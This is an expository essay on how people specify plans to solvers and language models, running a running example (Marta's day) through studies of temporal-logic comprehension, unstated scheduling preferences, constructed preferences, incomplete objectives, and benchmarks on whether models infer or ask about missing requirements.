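The participants did lean towards approval. More than half of their answers about valid specifications were right, compared with fewer than half about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit would mislead Marta about the specification in the first section, which required fifteen-minute gaps. She could easily picture a pleasant day with such gaps and approve the specification without thinking of the day on which she eats lunch at 8:30.

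People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who were familiar with the field reported high confidence in their answers. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an expert's confidence that a specification is safe is poor evidence of its safety.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable by humans, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

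In *STL* (2024), a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make people search more thoroughly. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw plans that satisfied the specification, either three winning plans before answering "valid" or one losing plan before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that the plans satisfied the specification.

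| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Random guessing would have given 50%. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, and these figures leave out eight people who gave up. In the unchecked group, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

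The examples could also confirm a wrong answer. Three winning plans show that a specification allows blue to win, but can't show that it prevents blue from losing. One participant found a better method, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught and ask whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such borderline plans and show them to the user.

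Both experiments used an artificial game that people had only just learned, and Marta knows her own days far better than they knew the game. But the game had a short, exact definition of winning, and Marta may not know all her own requirements.

Some researchers are more optimistic about untrained users. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic could use an interface called ASQ-IT to ask questions in finite-trace LTL about a simulated car's behaviour, and could understand the results. But they did not have to certify a rule for all future behaviour, and some still confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints they didn't understand.

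Language models can now write the formulas, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without expertise still struggle to tell whether a formula matches the requirement. It proposes short explanations linking each part of the sentence to a part of the formula, and timeline diagrams of the formula. Since the English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment didn't improve accuracy, such aids need testing on users before anyone relies on them.

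Another approach is to ask people only whether examples are acceptable, which is the judgement they make best. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the program starts with a large set of candidate formulas, and the user labels example traces as acceptable or unacceptable. Each label eliminates every candidate inconsistent with it. Suppose two of the candidates are Marta's shower rule with and without its □. A program could show her a day consisting of breakfast, run and meeting. This day satisfies the formula without □ but violates the one with it, so if Marta labels it unacceptable, the program eliminates the faulty candidate without showing her a formula. The method can't recover a requirement that none of the candidates expresses.

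### Dijkstra's defence of formal notation

In 1978 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that people should welcome the effort that formal notation requires. His essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* replies to a proposal to shift work from the user to the machine by giving it instructions in ordinary language.

Dijkstra objects that the choice of interface changes the total amount of work, not just how the two sides divide it. Communicating across an interface is also work, and a badly chosen interface can give both sides more to do. If Marta has to correct three agendas before her assistant understands what she means by "not too rushed", those corrections are part of the work of using plain language.

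Dijkstra's main argument is that formal notation rules out nonsense, because a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which are easy to check. He thinks ordinary language feels natural mostly because it lets people easily make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Marta's impossible lunch from the previous section could easily go unnoticed in a long message, but in the formal version it shows up immediately as a negative cycle. Dijkstra also believes that Greek mathematics stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

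The surveys of temporal logic support this only for some mistakes. When Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula for a blue light that alternates between on and off, two people wrote □(blue ∧ ○¬blue). This requires the light to be on at every instant and also off at the next, so no trace satisfies it, and a solver would report the contradiction. But the most common mistake, leaving out "always", produces a formula that makes sense but means something else, so a solver will accept it and plan accordingly. A specification can also make sense while omitting a requirement its writer forgot, as the one that put Marta's lunch at 8:30 did.

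How much nonsense a notation rules out also depends on its design. The students in *Little Tricky Logic* used a version of LTL that spelled the operator ○ as "after", so that "after red" meant "red is on at the next instant". Some wrote "red after green", as they would in English. The software silently inserted an "and" between the adjacent terms and accepted the formula with a meaning nobody intended. When the researchers reported this, the board that oversees the modelling language Alloy agreed to make such formulas an error. Dijkstra had praised early programming languages for similarly turning many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong results.

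He also suspected that machines that take instructions in a person's native language would be as hard to build as to use. Language models have made such machines widely available, so his argument now depends on their being hard to use.

### The specificity crossover

Exact statements can also be long. Wagner and colleagues argue that ordinary language can express loose requests briefly but needs many words for precise ones, and they prove a theorem about where the change occurs.

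The unit of length is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose Marta could have pictured any of 2⁴⁰ days (about a trillion), all equally likely. Identifying the day she has in mind then takes 40 bits, so its uncertainty, H(Y), is 40 bits.

The *task specificity*, σ, is the smallest amount of information about that day, I(Y; Ŷ), with which a planner can reliably return an acceptable plan. If all days are equally likely, it is

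σ = log₂(number of possible days ÷ number of acceptable days).

At σ = 0, Marta accepts any of the trillion possible days. At σ = 10 she accepts about one in a thousand, at σ = 35 only 32 in total, and at σ = 40 only the exact day she pictured.

The *translation gap*, Δ, is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a special subject. An efficient code gives common messages short codewords, and a message with probability q gets log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose half of all planned days include a commute, but only one in eight of the days people describe does, because a commute is too ordinary to mention. A code designed for planning would spend 1 bit on the commute, while a code that follows people's habits of speech would spend 3. Wagner and colleagues give the example of bananas, which are usually yellow, although people seldom say "yellow banana". The gap is the average excess over all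 outputs:

Δ = Σ p_M(y) log₂( p_M(y) / p_NL(y) ).

Here p_M(y) is how often the output y occurs in its own domain, and p_NL(y) is its probability in ordinary language. The excess is negative for some outputs, but its average is always zero or more. Wagner and colleagues also show that the average excess grows with the variety of domains one language has to cover.

The *redundancy*, R, is the number of bits by which a formal description exceeds the theoretical minimum, H(Y), so the description has length L_formal = H(Y) + R.

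The proof takes three steps.

1. By the inequality in the first section, I(Y; U) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ), and an acceptable plan needs I(Y; Ŷ) ≥ σ. Marta's words U must therefore carry at least σ bits.
2. Ordinary language adds the translation gap, so the length of her description is L_NL ≥ σ + Δ.
3. The formal description is H(Y) + R bits long, whatever σ is. Ordinary language can therefore be shorter only if σ + Δ < H(Y) + R, which means that σ must be below the threshold

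σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ.

With H(Y) = 40, R = 5 and Δ = 15, the threshold is 30 bits:

| Task specificity σ | Ordinary language | Formal description |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 25 | 45 |
| 30 | at least 45 | 45 |
| 35 | at least 50 | 45 |

Wagner and colleagues cite research by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend on users of the image generator Midjourney as evidence that people run into this limit. Over successive attempts, users wrote longer prompts and adopted "magic words" such as "4k" and "artstation" because these improved the pictures. The longer prompts fit the theory, though they don't show that a formal description would have been shorter. The magic words recall Dijkstra's guess that if people had only ever had ordinary language for instructing computers, they would have spent their time working from it towards a formal system.

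### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives only a minimum length for a message in ordinary language. At σ = 10, Marta's message must have at least 25 bits, but a rambling one could have 100, more than the 45-bit formal description. Ordinary language can therefore be shorter only below the threshold σ*. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ordinary language is redundant and that misunderstandings force people to repeat themselves, so in practice a message in words may stop being shorter well below σ*.

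The minimum also fails for very loose tasks. At σ = 0 Marta will accept any day and could say nothing, yet the formula gives a minimum of 15 bits. This happens because the second step of the proof adds all of Δ, the overhead for describing a complete day, to a message that may describe only a small part of one. If the overhead grew in proportion to the information, her message would need at least σ × (40 + 15)/40 bits. That is about 14 bits at σ = 10 instead of 25, and the threshold would move from 30 to about 33. The two calculations agree at σ = 40, where words need 55 bits and the formal description needs 45. Specifying one exact output therefore takes more bits in words as long as Δ exceeds R, but the threshold is less certain because it depends on how the overhead grows.

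Learning costs matter more. Wagner and colleagues say that the effort of learning a formal language may raise the threshold but should not eliminate it. Suppose that effort is worth K bits and the user spreads it over n plans. The threshold becomes

σ* = 30 + K/n.

No task can have a specificity above 40, so if K/n is more than 10, ordinary language can take less effort for every task, however exact. If K is 1,000, a user must make at least 100 plans before the crossover reappears. K is unlikely to be small, given the error rates among students who had taken a whole course.

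The biggest problem for planning is the theorem's definition of a formal description. Wagner and colleagues treat the output format itself as the formal language, so describing a picture formally means specifying every pixel, and describing a plan formally means writing out the finished agenda. If Marta could do that, she wouldn't need a planner.

Plans also take much less information to specify than pictures. Wagner and colleagues calculate that a picture of 250 by 250 pixels can require 1.5 million bits, or 300,000 characters in an alphabet of 32, which is about the length of a novel. Marta's four items can each start at any quarter of an hour in the day, which gives 96⁴ combinations, so specifying one takes about 26 bits, or six characters. Anyone can dictate such an agenda in a sentence, but finding a good one is hard.

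A constraint specification, like a plain request, describes a set of acceptable plans rather than writing out the agenda, and it can be just as brief. "I need a shower between my run and my meeting" has more characters than the formula for it. The length of a constraint specification therefore depends on σ too. Suppose that a constraint language designed for schedules has an overhead of 5 bits, compared with 15 for ordinary language. By the theorem's reasoning, the constraints need at least 15 bits at σ = 10 and at least 40 at σ = 35, while ordinary language needs at least 25 and 50. If both are as short as possible, the constraints are 10 bits shorter for both loose and strict requests, so there is no crossover.

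This comparison leaves out what a listener can infer but somebody has to enter for a solver, such as the usual time for lunch and the post office's hours. Suppose it takes 20 bits of constraints to exclude the days that no sensible person would propose. The formal specification then needs at least 35 bits at σ = 10 and 60 at σ = 35. Both are 10 bits more than ordinary language needs, provided the listener guesses the unstated requirements correctly.

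The constraints about lunch and opening hours can be reused the next day. Spread over n days, the 20 bits average 20/n bits a day. Ordinary language and constraints are equally long over two days, and the constraints are shorter from three days on. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. For planners, how often the same rules apply matters more than how exact the request is. Formalising the rules can be worth the effort for a company that draws up shifts under them every week, but probably isn't for Marta, who has a single unusual day to plan.

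Wagner and colleagues also conclude that, whatever the exact threshold, a user can state each part of a task in the language that suits it. Marta can enter her meeting as an exact time and leave "not too rushed" in words.

Even when a formal specification is shorter, its length is a poor guide to how much work it causes. The specifications in Siu and colleagues' experiment had only 17 to 49 symbols, and each valid one represented a set of winning plans. But participants misjudged more than half of the cases, and the number of symbols had no significant effect on whether they were right.

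## Requirements that users leave unstated

Participants in the temporal-logic experiments were always given a requirement to write down or check, but people who ask a planner for something often leave a requirement out. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when people schedule meetings.

### What meeting requests leave out

In a week-long diary study, 64 employees of a large technology company typed a request as if to a chatbot each time they scheduled a meeting. They then entered the details into a commercial calendar tool, looked at the times it suggested, and wrote down up to five preferences about them. They also noted what the calendar would have needed to contain for the tool to identify each preference. The diaries covered 114 meetings, which averaged 35 minutes and about four attendees.

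Of the initial requests, 57% gave no duration, 28% gave no time frame and 4% didn't name the attendees. Calendar tools usually get these facts by making the user fill in a form. But after filling in the form and seeing the suggestions, participants stated another 211 preferences, nearly two per meeting. Lawless and colleagues sorted them into seven types, and 54% were of the first type:

| Type | Example |
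|---|---|
| Time of day or day of the week | Tuesday or Wednesday, to leave a day for preparation |
| Existing calendar entries | An all-day "learning day" need not block the meeting |
| Events outside the work calendar | Before collecting a child |
| Position relative to other meetings | At least five minutes' break in between |
| Attendance | Two particular colleagues must be free |
| Duration | The session must last an hour |
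| Facilities | A free room that holds everyone attending in person |

Most of these examples would fit on one line of a constraint language. The tool missed them because nobody had entered them.

The participants' calendars often lacked the information too. Some people had commitments or habits they had never entered. Others knew a colleague's time zone or real working hours, or wondered whether a colleague's busy slot was a meeting or just time set aside for work. One participant was seeing one of the attendees alone at 2 p.m. and wanted the group meeting before then, to keep that conversation for other topics. So a planner that can read Marta's calendar may still lack much of what it needs to infer her wishes.

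The 211 preferences are an incomplete count of what people left unsaid. The participants all worked for one company, and they wrote down only what the suggested times brought to mind. The diaries also don't show which preferences people already had and which they formed when they saw a suggestion.

### Preferences that form on seeing a proposal

Ten of the diary participants tried MeetMate, a scheduling system that Lawless and colleagues built after the diary study. One of them insisted throughout the session on the earliest time when all the required people were free. At the end, this participant objected to a late-afternoon slot because they had been at work since 7 a.m. The slot fitted the participant's stated rule, so a solver given that rule would have booked it.

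The participant may have forgotten to mention this preference, or may have only just formed it. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. In one experiment, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets. The first gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% asked a higher price for the second. If they had already ranked the bets, both questions should have produced the same order.

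Slovic describes another experiment that is relevant to the weights in PDDL3. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives. A modeller who decides how many minutes a second trip into town is worth is also setting a value that makes two options equal. The resulting weights may rank two plans differently than the modeller would after seeing both.

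Slovic applies this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Two groups of economists also eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated choices, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Marta probably has a stable preference about when to eat lunch, because she has eaten it thousands of times, but she probably doesn't have stable preferences for a holiday in a country she has never visited.

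Travel seems to work this way. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. They found that constraints and preferences emerged and changed as people explored their options. The agents used various strategies to draw these out of clients. The two AI tools that the travellers tried in 2024 tended to produce an itinerary too soon.

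Users sometimes can't state a preference even when asked, because they may not know enough to answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a boot. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. For each feature, participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 needed help with at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so these figures don't show that people would have stood by their answers.

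Until the hiker knows what lug depth is, there is no preference to write down, either in logic or in plain English.

### Incomplete contracts

Even people who know what they want leave much of it unstated. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives that designers give AI systems with contracts, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as incomplete. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible circumstance. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

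The parties to a contract can't foresee everything, and thinking through and drafting every clause would cost too much. They also leave out conditions that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a term open deliberately, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallel reasons for gaps in AI objectives, and call them "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

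Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom supply *implied terms*. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because they expect to be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no penalty for breaking the vase. Similarly, a solver may plan a visit to a closed post office if nobody has entered its hours.

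### Maximising an incomplete objective

A gap does most damage when a program maximises something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a model in which a person cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J of them, fewer than L, in the machine's objective. They assume that:

- the person's utility, U, increases with every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that the machine can't raise them all indefinitely;
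- each attribute has a minimum value;
- the objective increases with every attribute it includes, and the machine pushes it as high as it can go.

Suppose Marta has ten hours to divide among work, meals and rest, and the planner's objective counts only hours of work. To Marta, doubling her work is worth three points, and doubling her meals or her rest is worth one point each. If w, m and r are the hours, then

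U = 3 log₂ w + log₂ m + log₂ r, with w + m + r ≤ 10.

| Work (the planner's objective) | Meals | Rest | Value to Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 3 h | 3 h | 9.2 |
| 6 h | 2 h | 2 h | 9.8 |
| 8 h | 1 h | 1 h | 9.0 |
| 9 h | 30 min | 30 min | 7.5 |
| 9 h 54 min | 3 min | 3 min | 1.3 |

The first two extra hours of work improve her day. Beyond six hours, more work makes it worse, but the planner's score keeps rising.

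Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the machine settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. This is because if Marta had more than the minimum rest, the planner could score higher by converting a little of it into work, so it would not have settled.

A minimum is not necessarily disastrous, but their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be *compact*. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If and only if this condition holds, maximising any incomplete objective eventually drives utility down to any chosen level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

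Marta's formula meets the condition if the attributes are the logarithms of her hours, which have no lower limit. Each halving of her rest takes away another point, and work can't make up for that because it can't exceed ten hours. If a day without rest took away only a fixed two points, the planner would still remove all her rest, but she would lose no more than two points from that. A fixed loss is more realistic for a single day, so the first theorem matters more to Marta than the second.

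### Satisfying constraints without maximising

The theorems don't apply to a planner that only has to satisfy constraints. Suppose Marta asks for at least six hours of work, and the planner divides her ten hours among work, meals and rest in whole hours. Fifteen divisions meet her request, and nothing in the request favors the one with ten hours of work. But only six of them include at least an hour each for meals and rest, so a planner that picks one of the fifteen at random has a 60% chance of leaving out meals, rest or both.

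Economists sometimes recommend weakening an objective for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the argument that teachers should be paid a fixed salary because rewarding test scores would draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. In Marta's case, the planner could ignore any work beyond six hours. It would then have no incentive to take her other four hours or to protect them.

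Solvers rarely pick at random among the plans that satisfy the constraints. The solver that put dinner in mid-morning was finishing the day as early as possible, and MeetMate starts with the earliest of the times that score equally well. A tie-breaking rule like this is itself an incomplete objective, because it favors an early time even when that conflicts with something the user wanted but didn't state.

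A constraint protects an omitted wish only up to the minimum it sets. If Marta requires at least an hour each for meals and rest, and the planner still maximises work, she gets eight hours of work and exactly one hour each for meals and rest. That day is worth 9.0 points to her, less than the 9.2 she would have had with only four hours of work.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well stated requirements lead to acceptable plans. It used 88 travel-planning tasks, each with a simulated user whose full preferences were hidden. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, searched for a plan that met the specification it received.

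| Specification | Tasks with an acceptable plan |
|---|---|
| Only fixed facts, such as destination and dates | 8% |
| The same, plus the user's stated preferences | 12% |
| The same, plus one trade-off the user would accept | 55% |

The stated preferences were therefore only slightly better than none. But the test was strict. A plan counted as acceptable only if it was about as good for the user as the best plan their request allowed, and returning no plan counted as a failure.

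The requests also ruled out plans that the users would have liked. In one example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but would accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30 on average. The correct constraint is

rating ≥ 3.8 ∨ (rating ≥ 3.3 ∧ price < 30),

where ∨ means "or". This is easy to write, but the traveller can't know where to set the lower rating without seeing which restaurants are available. Users can therefore lose good plans by stating a preference too strictly as well as by leaving one out.

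### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to forbid the machine to change any attribute its objective omits. With a suitable objective, every gain in the machine's score is then a real gain for the person. But the restriction may make any gain impossible. If Marta's ten-hour day starts with four hours of work and three each of meals and rest, a planner that can't change meals or rest can't add any work. The rule also needs a starting point, which a planner doesn't have when it builds a day from scratch.

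It is also unclear how a machine could preserve attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that "minimise impact" is often the wrong rule. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds a broken vase, although the patients may mind very much if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want machines to learn how a community would judge an action, as the worker carrying boxes does, but they offer this as a research programme, not a finished method.

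The other remedy is for the person to check the world regularly, and either change the objective or switch the machine off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the machine wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes into those in its objective. The person should then give it an objective made up of the attributes that are currently worth most per unit of the limited resource. On Marta's initial day, an extra hour of work is worth about 1.1 points and an extra hour of meals or rest about 0.5, so "more work" is a good objective for now.

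She has to withdraw it in time. If the planner takes all the extra hours from meals, she should stop the planner at 5.25 hours of work and 1.75 of meals, when a little more of either is worth the same to her. Her day is then worth 9.6 points instead of the 9.8 she could have had, because she still has more rest than she needs.

Combining the remedies solves this problem. In each round, the objective includes only the attributes that are worth most and least at that moment, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. For Marta, the next round would exchange some rest for work or meals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible state, but their proof relies on the assumptions behind both remedies. The process also requires Marta to know what another hour of each activity is worth to her, and research on constructed preferences suggests that she may not know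 until she sees a plan.

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of finding requirements that users hadn't stated. With the same language model and a limit of ten answers from the user, asking questions led to acceptable plans in 22% of tasks. Showing the user one plan at a time from outside the current specification raised this to 35%, and most of the improvement came from the first few plans. AI agents free to choose their own approach used only about a tenth of their actions to show plans. Showing plans still fell well short of the 55% achieved with a single correct trade-off.

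The simulated users had fixed preferences and judged every plan exactly, which real people may not do. As a check, 20 people made choices for travellers who were described to them. Most of them agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other.

What a system learns about a user in one session may not hold in the next. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as salary and commute, and then to choose between two offers. By the time they chose, their ratings had shifted in favour of the offer they picked, but a week later the shift had disappeared. In a second experiment with 82 students, it disappeared within 15 minutes.

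This limits how much work reusing a formal specification can save. The post office will probably have the same hours next week, but if Marta's planner also stores what she said while choosing between two agendas, it may keep enforcing a preference she held only at that moment.

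## How language models fill in unstated requirements

If Marta doesn't give a time for lunch, a solver picks whatever time best meets its objective, which is how her lunch ended up at 8:30. A language model given the same message will usually put lunch at around noon. This default comes from two stages of training.

### From the request to a default

A language model writes a plan piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the request and the plan so far. It learns these probabilities by predicting text that people have written. Diaries, emails and itineraries rarely include the rule that lunch is at midday, but most of the lunches in them happen then.

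The wording of the request shifts the probabilities towards plans for similar situations. If s stands for a kind of day, the probability of a plan y given a request u is

P(y | u) = Σ P(s | u) · P(y | s, u), summed over all kinds of day.

This is only a way of interpreting the model's probabilities, so the model needn't contain a list of kinds of day. Suppose the words "project meeting" make an office day 90% likely, and people eat lunch around noon on 95% of office days and 20% of other days. The probability of a noon lunch is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 88%. If Marta mentions that she is working nights this week, and the probability of an office day drops to 10%, the probability of a noon lunch falls to about 28%, which changes the default even though she hasn't mentioned lunch. The model fills in the usual order of events and common courtesies, such as leaving a few minutes to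 spare before a meeting, in the same way.

A model that has only learned to predict text might continue Marta's message with another errand. Developers therefore train it further on ratings of its answers. A common method maximises the average rating minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is

P_new(y | u) ∝ P_old(y | u) · exp(r(u, y) / β),

where r is the rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a 60% probability to reading "not too rushed" as a request for gaps, and 40% to reading it as permission to drop the errand. If raters score the first reading higher by 2β, its probability rises to 92%.

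Raters tend to reward the interpretation a cooperative listener would choose. Wagner and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how speakers rely on such listeners to understand more than the words literally mean. They add that the listener must understand the particular speaker's context, knowledge and preferences, which ratings pooled over many people can't supply. For example, if most raters like morning runs, training favours a morning run for everybody.

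Conversation between people may also be the wrong guide to what someone wants from an AI. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that models' assumptions about what a user wants were closer to what people expect from other people than to what they expect from AI. People expected information and practical help significantly more often from an AI than from another person.

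Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied where such guesses come from in three deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. One of the agents used GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The researchers removed details from nearly 900 research questions and checked whether the words in each search came from the user's question, earlier searches, retrieved documents or none of these. When details were missing, fewer words came from the question, and in most cases more came from outside all three sources. Those words most likely came from what the model learned in training.

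### Common knowledge, context and personal taste

How well a default works depends on what kind of requirement is missing. Some requirements are common knowledge, such as having lunch in the middle of the day. Others are facts that a model can find if it has access to them and looks, such as the post office's opening hours or an allergy that Marta mentioned last week. Others are personal preferences, such as whether she likes to run before breakfast, and without a record of these a model can only choose what is most common. If 70% of people share the majority preference on each of three unrelated matters, a plan built from defaults matches all three preferences for only about 34% of people.

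*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of them, and automatic checkers tested the outputs for all 20. The models tested, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs for a prompt met it.

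| Unstated requirement | Guessed |
|---|---|
| Format, such as a summary at the beginning | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Conditional, such as a warning about the weather | 22.9% |

Most outputs could still have been right despite these figures, because the 98% threshold is demanding. On average, leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6%. Conditional requirements are harder because they apply only in some cases. A traveller needs a visa reminder only for a trip abroad, and the post office's hours matter to Marta only because she has a parcel to collect.

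The guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt stated, success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as success on a stated one. Updates to a model had a similar effect. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. A travel adviser that mentions visas in testing may therefore stop doing so after an update. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow long lists of requirements less reliably than short ones.

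Newer models still miss facts that are available to them. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the model has to correct the sound balance, which is skewed to the right, and turn on mono audio, because each earbud would otherwise carry only half of a stereo recording. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, so the model also has to restart it. The model can discover all of this by checking the settings.

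The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests. The scores are more useful for comparing versions. GPT-5 scored 44.9%, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%, so a newer version can be worse. In the 156 partly successful attempts that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, models often acted without looking at the calendar or the current settings. Letting the models reason for longer raised scores by 1.5 points at most.

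Models have trouble satisfying personal preferences even when given them in writing. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations about travel in China. Each model received a profile of the traveller, including details such as budget, mobility and preferred pace. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the best plans overall, scored 90% on requirements stated in the conversation, 64% on preferences from the profile, and 39% on comfort and pace. Of its valid plans, 99% had a problem with pace, such as too little rest or tight connections. The pace test may be too strict, since nearly all of these plans failed it, but "not too rushed" is evidently hard to satisfy even when the model is told the traveller wants it.

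A planner can also infer preferences from what a person has done before. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) trains an agent to plan trips from a record of the user's past behaviour, without asking any questions. Such a record can be misleading, because a series of cheap hotels may reflect an employer's budget rather than the traveller's taste.

### When models ask

A model can also ask the user. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions. Some were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When given only the questions themselves, the models requested clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous,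 so the 60–80% figure overstates their ability to recognise ambiguity.

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly points out that models learn mainly to answer questions, and much less to decide when to ask them. People, too, rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to in the collaborative task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) analyses, and usually acted on an assumption.

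More recent models ask more often, but they still miss a lot. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. The models could put questions to a simulated colleague who had the missing details. These are the results for the database tasks, where a success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts:

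| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

A model fails if it overlooks a single gap, which is why the success rates are so low. If it has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that nobody could fill by guessing, so the results show whether models ask when they must, not how often a guess would have been good enough.

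Many gaps became apparent only once the work had started. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also access the database. Similarly, a planner may have a reason to ask Marta whether the parcel could wait until Thursday only once it finds that the errand clashes with something else.

Telling a model to ask more doesn't make its questions better. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether eight models would ask about lasting rules that would matter in later sessions, and six rarely did. When models had to ask a question in every session, at most about 10% of the questions uncovered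 a rule that mattered later, compared with 10–22% for the four models that asked without being forced to.

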